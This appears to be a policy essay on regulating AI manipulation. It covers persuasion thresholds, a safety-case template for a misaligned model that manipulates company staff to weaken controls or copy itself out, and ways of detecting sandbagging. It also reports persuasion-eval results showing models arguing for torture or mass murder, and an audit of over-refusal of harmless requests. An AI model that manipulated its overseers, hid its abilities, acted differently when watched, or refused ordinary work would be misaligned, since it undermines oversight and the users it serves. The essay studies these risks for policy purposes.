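A capability threshold is hard to set because it depends on which people the model is compared with and under what conditions. The newest models already beat canvassers and elite debaters in text conversations, so they would exceed a threshold based on either group. But their lead over the coached debaters depended on writing faster, so the same model could be above or below the threshold depending on whether its typing speed was limited. A developer would at least have to fix the medium, the time allowed, the topics and the human comparison group in advance.

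Even then the level would be partly arbitrary, but so are speed limits, and they still save lives. A human baseline could similarly mark the point at which a developer must investigate further and add safeguards. But it can't show that every model below it is safe, just as staying under the speed limit doesn't show that a driver is safe. The threshold argument depends on models below the level being safe, because developers treat them as acceptable without further safeguards.

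Developers could make the claim more convincing with better statistics. Vaccaro and colleagues object to safety claims that rest on finding "no significant difference", because a small study will often miss a real difference. They recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then have to show that the true difference is smaller. To do this for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind would have had to choose a margin, such as three percentage points, and recruit enough people to rule out a larger gap between that model and its predecessor. Developers could adopt this method immediately, and it would improve the evidence whatever capability threshold they chose.

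### A single official

Thresholds look much more promising in narrow scenarios, such as when a model targets one minister or central banker. Reach hardly matters there, so the danger depends mostly on how well the model manipulates.

A developer could build a test around such a case. Volunteers with government experience would work through a long briefing and make a decision, some with an honest assistant, some with an assistant that secretly steers them, and some with none. The developer would count how often each group makes the wrong decision. Another group could have a human adviser who tries to mislead them, which would show whether the model poses more risk than the dishonest advisers governments already face. If the steered group did no worse than the group with the human adviser, within a margin chosen beforehand, the developer would have a fairly strong argument that the model adds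 little risk in this scenario.

The inbox task in the study by Zaman and colleagues resembles a small part of this test, because the model could hide what its user needed to see. Llama 3.3 70B buried messages on the forbidden topic 72 percentage points more often than other messages when its instructions permitted it, and about 20 points more often even when it was instructed never to let the topic matter. Claude Opus 4.7 hardly ever buried any. This difference would matter to a government choosing an assistant for a minister's office.

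Reach still matters in narrow scenarios, since a hostile state could target many officials at once. But the number of people who can set interest rates or order a military strike is small and roughly known, unlike the number of voters a chatbot might reach. A developer could therefore work out how low a model's success rate has to be. The result would apply only to that kind of target, and a model that passed could still cause harm through millions of ordinary conversations.

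### Lawful and harmful uses of the same words

The last premise is that developers can block harmful uses of a model above the threshold while allowing legitimate ones. This is harder for persuasion than for pathogens, because developers usually can't tell from a request for persuasion whether the use is harmful, as they often can with pathogens.

Someone might ask a model for a friendly message from a local resident explaining why she will vote against a new bridge. This is ordinary politics if a real resident sends it to her neighbours, but a covert influence campaign if an operator abroad sends it from 50,000 invented accounts. The text may be identical in both cases, and the model receives only the request. The harm depends on who sends the message, whether they are honest about who they are, and how many copies they send.

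Models in the experiments persuaded mainly with facts and evidence, so a filter for manipulative wording, such as appeals to fear or guilt, would miss the most persuasive messages. It could also flag an honest road safety campaign that frightens people about drink-driving. A stricter filter that weakened all persuasion would make the model less useful to lawyers, charities, teachers and anyone writing a letter of complaint.

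Cyber risk raises a similar difficulty, because security staff test networks with the same techniques criminals use to break into them. Companies have responded by giving verified professionals more access than the public. For example, OpenAI started a trusted access programme when it classed GPT-5.5 as high risk for cyberattacks in April 2026. If developers can separate users this way for hacking, they might also do it for persuasion.

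This reply has two problems. First, nobody has shown that such programmes reduce the risk enough. On Anterola and colleagues' central figures, safeguards would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of public access to bring the added cyber harm below $1 billion a year. They offer this as a target for auditors to check, not as something any company has achieved. Second, and more seriously, security professionals are a fairly small group whose credentials a company can check, whereas almost everyone has a legitimate reason to persuade somebody. A company can't reserve persuasion for verified users without excluding most of the people it serves.

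Safeguards can still work against some kinds of manipulation. A model can refuse to pose as someone's bank, since hardly anyone has a good reason to ask for that. A company can also look at accounts instead of single messages. Ten thousand accounts that run the same script about the same referendum are suspicious even if every message is polite and accurate. To rely on this monitoring in a safety case, the developer would need evidence of how many staged campaigns it catches, how quickly, and how many genuine campaigners it shuts out by mistake. The threshold would then contribute little to the argument, because these safeguards apply to a moderately persuasive model as much as to a highly persuasive one. They would not help with open models that people run on their own computers.

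### A safety case for models that manipulate their developers

The most developed template for a safety case about manipulation covers a narrower danger. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI company that internally uses a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal contrary to what its developers or users want. The model influences employees to weaken the controls on it. They might give it more access than it should have, or gradually come to see safety rules as obstacles.

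The safety case starts from a claim that the risk is no higher than a stated limit. In Dassanayake and colleagues' example, the company claims that the chance of the model copying itself out of the company is at most one in a million per year. They want the company to address manipulation separately under this claim, alongside hacking. The company can support the claim with three kinds of argument.

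| Argument | What the company claims | What its evidence would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't manipulate employees successfully even if it tried | It fails in realistic tests with people, at its full ability |
| Control | The company would stop an attempt before it did unacceptable damage | Safeguards catch or block attempts by a model that is really trying |
| Trustworthiness | The model wouldn't try | Its good behaviour doesn't depend on knowing that someone is watching |

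The inability argument, that a model is not capable enough to manipulate people, relies on a threshold. Dassanayake and colleagues think that realistic tests need human participants, and that comparing the model with human persuaders would help interpret the results. They recommend testing a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, or training it further to bring out its abilities. One result they suggest would be sufficient is 99% confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of attempts on each task.

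To meet that standard, a company would need about 4,600 attempts on each task without a single success. If every attempt needed a new volunteer, two tasks would take roughly as many people as all nine of Google DeepMind's experiments combined. The volunteers should also resemble employees of an AI company, who are harder to recruit than members of a survey panel.

Even this result wouldn't support the example claim by itself. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of working, the total risk would stay below one in a million per year only if the model made fewer than one attempt per thousand years. A model that talks to hundreds of employees every day could try much more often. The company would therefore also need evidence that its controls stop attempts or that the model hardly ever makes them.

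A company can also argue indirectly that a model can't manipulate people successfully because it lacks the abilities this requires. Dassanayake and colleagues list understanding its own situation, planning over the long term and grasping what other people think and feel. They consider this argument weaker than direct testing, because the list may be incomplete and strength in one ability may make up for weakness in another. For example, a model that reads people well might need little planning to manipulate someone in a short conversation.

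Any argument that a model is safe because it lacks a capability must also rule out sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in a test. A misaligned model has a reason to hide how well it manipulates people, and hiding it is itself a form of deception. Testers can vary the setting and the signs that someone is monitoring the model, and look for sudden improvements. They can also add random noise to the model's parameters. A model that isn't sandbagging should get steadily worse, while one that is may do better at first because the noise disrupts the sandbagging. Dassanayake and colleagues caution that these methods can't yet give complete assurance.

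Under the control argument, the company would simultaneously monitor conversations for signs of manipulation, limit or rewrite what the model sends to employees, and prepare staff and technical systems to resist it. Rewriting the model's messages in neutral language, for example, would remove much of their emotional pull. The company would then test these measures against a model instructed to get past them.

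Dassanayake and colleagues think companies will have to rely on trustworthiness once models become too capable to control reliably, but they consider current methods of showing it largely insufficient. Testers can give a model what looks like a chance to misbehave unobserved, but an untrustworthy model may behave well because it recognises the test, so good behaviour is only weak evidence that a model is trustworthy.

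The template avoids several difficulties that mass persuasion poses. An AI company knows who its employees are and can record every conversation they have with the model. The harm is a definite event, such as the model's weights leaving the company, so failure is clearly distinct from success. The company can restrict what the model says to staff without weakening it for the public, and it can require a second person to approve sensitive decisions.

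A capability threshold shares one difficulty with every other safeguard against manipulation. Dassanayake and colleagues admit that an attempt to steer a decision may look just like helpful advice. If a model recommends dropping a safety project, it may be pursuing its own goal, or the project may be a poor one. Someone has to check the evidence behind the recommendation to tell the difference, and companies use these models partly to avoid that work.

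Most of the evidence needed to fill in the template is still missing. In 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues thought companies could rely on inability arguments for the models of the time, but noted that nobody had yet tested a model that used manipulation to pursue a misaligned goal. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) found that eight experts disagreed widely about how well persuasion would work in such scenarios. The team has not yet run the experiments with people that could settle the question.

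## Duties that do not depend on a threshold

Several premises behind a capability threshold fail for mass manipulation, but a regulator can still ask developers to limit which requests their models fulfill, monitor how people use them, report serious cases, and make it harder for one operator to reach millions of people. None of these duties requires a decision about how persuasive a model may be.

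| Duty | What the developer does | Evidence it yields | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on conduct | Trains the model to refuse some kinds of persuasion and tests whether it does | How often the model attempts harmful persuasion, by topic | Anyone with access to the model |
| Monitoring after release | Looks for suspicious patterns in conversations and accounts | Number and nature of suspected campaigns | Mostly the developer alone |
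| Incident reports | Describes serious cases to an authority | Dates, victims, causes and responses | The authority, if it hears of the case |
| Controls on reach | Limits automated accounts, checks political customers, labels AI | Accounts blocked, customers verified | Auditors who try to get round the controls |

### Limits on what a model will do

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval. The test has 600 statements in six groups of 100: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial political views, conspiracy theories, claims that would weaken human control over AI, and calls for plainly terrible acts such as murder, torture and child abuse.

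Researchers instruct the model under test to persuade a user of one statement. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out disagreeing, and the two talk for three rounds. Another copy of GPT-4o judges whether each of the model's messages was an attempt at persuasion, and a smaller model identifies refusals. The test doesn't measure whether the user is persuaded, so it can cover topics that would be unethical to try on volunteers.

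Every model argued for the harmless statements every time, and most also argued for the controversial views and conspiracy theories. The models differed widely on the plainly harmful statements. The 2026 figures come from an update, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Results from | Attempts on plainly harmful topics |
|---|---|---|
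| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini | 2025 | On most topics |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 59 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | About 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | Over 15% on physical violence, refusals on human trafficking |
| o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 8B | 2025 | Almost none |
| GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 | 2026 | Near zero |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2026 | Nearly all |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2026 | Far fewer than Gemini 3 Pro |

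GPT-4o's compliance also varied by subject. It argued for torture in 91% of cases, for physical violence in 83%, for human trafficking in 67%, for the sexual assault of minors in 54% and for mass murder in 48%. When the researchers asked it to help commit such acts, it refused all 100 requests. Its safety training seems to have covered helping with a crime but not persuading someone else to commit one.

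Gemini 3 Pro's result is the best argument for testing conduct, because Google DeepMind had cleared the model three months earlier. Nothing in the company's published findings indicated that the model would argue for mass murder on request.

A conduct test is also easy to run. The researchers published their code, and a full run takes about ten minutes through a company's API. The AI judge agreed with the majority of three human raters on 84% of a sample chosen to include hard cases. When five different models judged the same GPT-4o conversations, the measured rate of persuasion attempts on harmful topics ranged from 56% to 65%. That is precise enough to distinguish GPT-4o from a model that almost always refuses. The judge could not reliably grade how strongly a message tried to persuade, so the test suits a rule about whether a model tries to persuade, but not one about how hard it tries.

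Small differences in the set-up can change the result. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90% at its low reasoning setting, in which it thinks less before answering, and about 25% at the high one. The rate was 75% when the researchers removed two sentences from the instructions, one describing the exercise as research and one urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. The rate also fluctuated a lot across successive versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A regulator would have to test every version at its worst setting, or a company could pass with a favourable one.

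More seriously, this kind of rule can't extend to ordinary politics. Few people want a model that refuses to argue for rent control, so a covert campaign on rent control would get all the text it needed. The test also gives the model an explicit order, and Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that a model steering people towards its own goal, over weeks and without instructions, is a different case.

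Stricter refusals can block harmless requests, and they don't reliably make models safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 41% of harmless prompts and still complied with 12% of harmful ones. Many of the refused harmless prompts concerned persuasion or political disagreement. A conduct rule should therefore count both refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones as errors.

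### Watching what people do with a released model

A campaign may be detectable from patterns of use even if each message looks like ordinary politics. Measure 3.5 of the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires signatories to keep gathering information about a model for as long as it is on the market. Its suggested methods, none of them mandatory, include anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, social media monitoring, and privacy-preserving analysis of the model's inputs and outputs.

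In such an analysis, an AI model could write a one-line description of each conversation, without names. Software would group similar descriptions, and staff would see only the groups that involve many accounts. If 300 accounts opened in the same week all ran a chatbot posing as a resident of one town, that group would stand out. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations shows that AI raters can identify patterns that occur in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

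Outsiders can check only part of this. The code requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish how they select evaluators, and they may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally may not delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. Models similarly safe to an older one are exempt here too.

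These are good terms, but they give access to the model, not to records of its use. An evaluator could rerun the Attempt to Persuade test on a version without safeguards, but couldn't verify a company's claim that it had found only three influence campaigns that year. The code mentions support for independent research on a model's effects, but only as one example of monitoring. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks such as those to elections. That could help them find AI-written posts on a social network, but it wouldn't give them private conversations with an assistant unless the Commission brought the assistant under those rules.

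Auditors could fill part of this gap by staging campaigns. They might open a few hundred accounts, have them argue with one another about an invented referendum, and see whether the company notices. If the company caught eight of ten staged campaigns and had reported twelve real ones, auditors could crudely estimate the true number at fifteen. That assumes real campaigns are no harder to spot, which is doubtful because real operators adapt. But the test would at least measure how well the company looks, which matters because a company that looks less carefully finds fewer campaigns.

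Monitoring misses open models that people run on their own computers. A government could also use it to identify its opponents, for example by finding everyone who is trying to change minds about a referendum.

### What a manipulation incident report would contain

The code's rules for serious incidents require a signatory to report the dates, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. The signatory must also report what it has done and what it recommends that the authorities do. Later reports add an analysis of causes, including the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguard that failed, as well as related patterns from monitoring.

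A report on a covert election campaign would also need to give the number of accounts, conversations and people reached, how long the conversations lasted, and whether the people knew they were talking to a machine. Most public descriptions of influence operations since 2024 omit the number of people reached, and without it nobody can tell a nuisance from a serious attempt. The report should include the operator's instructions to the model and explain how the company found the campaign, since a tip from a journalist suggests that the monitoring failed. The company usually wouldn't know how many people changed their minds, and the form should let it say that.

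Whether the AI Office would receive such a report depends on what the model's involvement led to. The deadlines start when the company knows of that involvement or has good reason to suspect it.

| Result | First report due within | Manipulation case it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | An AI caller tricks engineers into shutting down a power grid |
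| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | A chatbot talks an employee into handing over passwords |
| A death | 10 days | A chatbot encourages a user's suicide |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Automated fraud against pensioners; possibly a covert election campaign |

In one respect, these rules cover more manipulation than the code's risk list does. The company has to report the suicide of a single user, even though it falls outside the list's entry on harmful manipulation.

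The reporting rules fit the election campaign worst, though the entry seems written for that case. None of the triggers mentions elections. The company would have to decide that the campaign breached a duty under EU law that protects fundamental rights, and its lawyers could reasonably say that covert but truthful messages didn't. If the campaign changed only beliefs, there might be nothing to report. The American state laws wouldn't require a report either, since their reporting duty doesn't cover deceiving the public.

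A legislature could fix this fairly easily by making the trigger a fact the company can observe, such as a network of accounts that hides who is behind it and uses the model to contact more than 10,000 people about an election. That figure is only an illustration, and it wouldn't need to be justified the way a capability threshold does, because it wouldn't mark the point at which persuasion becomes dangerous.

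Even then the scheme would depend on companies reporting incidents themselves. To make that easier, the code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the Commission learned of some of the 2026 incidents with escaped AI agents from the press, and an escaped agent is much easier to notice than a chatbot with a hidden purpose.

### Controls on reach

Much of the harm from mass persuasion depends on how many people it reaches, so developers could limit its reach directly. The code's examples of safety measures include allowing only vetted users access and giving AI agents identifiers that others can recognise.

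Caps on use work only if accounts are hard to get. Suppose an operator wants a million conversations of ten messages each within 30 days, and the developer allows each account 500 messages a day. The operator needs about 670 accounts. If an account takes only an email address, a script can open them all in an afternoon. Requiring a different identity document for each account would make this much harder, but it would also make access harder for dissidents who have good reasons to stay anonymous. An auditor can test how hard accounts are to get by trying to open them in bulk.

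Developers could also ask political customers to prove who they are and who pays them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) describes such a rule in the EU for political advertising. Advertisers must identify political adverts, name the sponsor and, if they used personal data to choose the recipients, explain how. The regulation doesn't govern chatbots, but a developer that applied the same idea to its customers could replace a general restriction on campaigning, such as the one in OpenAI's usage rules, with permission for campaigns that identify themselves. The resulting register would be useful to an electoral commission, but a foreign operator would sign up as a market research firm, so the register would mostly contain honest campaigns.

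### Whether labels reduce persuasion

Governments have gone further with labelling than with any other control. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system.

Early studies of AI labels gave mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes some experiments in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-generated, and others in which the label hardly mattered. Such ratings don't show whether people changed their minds. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) measured the opinions of 1,601 Americans before and after they read an AI-written message about a policy, which was attributed to an expert AI model, to a human expert or to nobody. The messages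 moved opinions by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. The labels made no significant difference, although 92% of the people who saw a label believed it.

Studies of conversations conflict on whether a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is an AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had a chatbot argue against 955 people's unfounded beliefs. It did equally well whether it was introduced as an AI or as an "expert", though only 45% of the people who met the "expert" clearly described it as human afterwards. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, ran a similar experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Belief fell by about 7 points when people thought they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought it was a human, excluding 87 people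 who doubted that their partner was human. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the results differ because health matters more to people personally, or because attitudes to chatbots have soured.

Neither experiment quite tests Article 50, because most chatbot users already know they are talking to a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested that situation directly in July 2026. They randomly split 1,500 British adults into three groups and had a chatbot argue for a policy with them.

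- With no label, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points.
- With a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, it rose by 13.1 points.
- With the same label plus the chatbot's aim and actual instructions, including the order to hide that aim, it rose by 6.3 points.

In all three groups, 98% to 99% of people said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. Only one group knew that the AI was trying to persuade them, and people in that group argued back more and supported stronger penalties for the campaign.

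An AI label therefore probably has little effect on an openly artificial chatbot. It could matter more for an agent that poses as a neighbour, though Boissin and colleagues' result leaves that in doubt, and the operator of such an agent is the least likely to attach a label.

A notice about intent seems more useful, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that it relies on operators to describe their purpose honestly. On its own service, a developer could avoid relying on operators by generating the notice from their hidden instructions. The developer may not need to know the operator's purpose at all. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned people in general terms that companies and others can prompt AI models to persuade, and that the models may present facts selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208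 Americans, such warnings reduced the change in political attitudes by about 48%. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

Warnings may also make good arguments less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT corrected economic errors, and a warning that it was biased against the participant's party made the corrections 28% less effective and lowered trust in AI. Orchinik and Rand's more neutral wording did not significantly reduce trust, but they haven't tested it on a chatbot that was correct about a factual question. People might also stop reading a warning they see every day. Even a warning that halves the effect of each conversation does not limit the number of conversations.

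### Whether a listed risk needs a pass mark

A legislature could put manipulation on its frontier AI risk list and attach only duties that do not depend on a threshold. People who think this would be enough can argue that the main purpose of a listing is to make developers investigate the risk, since nobody else can, and that the evidence they gather might one day support a proper threshold. The EU code already accepts something similar for risks outside its four compulsory ones.

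The objection to such duties is that an entry on a risk list matters because it can stop a release. If a company has to test, monitor and report but never has to conclude that a model is too dangerous, it can satisfy the entry with paperwork. Companies would then ask for the same treatment of other risks that are hard to measure, such as loss of control, and a small regulator would have to divide its staff among more files. OpenAI's rule that it tracks only measurable risks reflects a similar concern for keeping a list focused. Its document for regulators covers harmful manipulation in a single paragraph, which shows how thin entries might become.

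Including a risk without an agreed threshold doesn't by itself dilute a list. Biological weapons have no agreed threshold, and nobody takes that as a reason to drop them. But for biological weapons a harmless level of ability probably exists, even if nobody can locate it yet, and for mass persuasion it may not. Someone who objects to dilution can therefore accept a risk whose threshold hasn't been found yet and still reject one that has no threshold to find.

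One solution is to publish two lists, one of risks that can stop a release and one of risks that only create duties for the developer. OpenAI's tracked and research categories work this way, but the precedent is discouraging because the company left persuasion out of both.

Some of these duties can have their own pass mark. A rule could forbid the release of a model that attempts to argue for plainly harmful acts in more than 10% of cases at its worst setting. This rule would have stopped Gemini 3 Pro and let through GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which shows that developers can meet it. A company could also fail by not detecting enough staged campaigns or by missing a reporting deadline. The dilution objection is right about a duty to monitor "appropriately", but it is much weaker against duties like these. The EU code would need an amendment to accept them as the test for manipulation, since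 they don't measure capability.

The objection still applies to elections. A conduct test can stop a model that recruits for terrorists, but a model that writes excellent arguments about a referendum should pass it. The other duties might help catch the people who misuse that model, or reduce the number of voters they reach, but none would require its developer not to release it.
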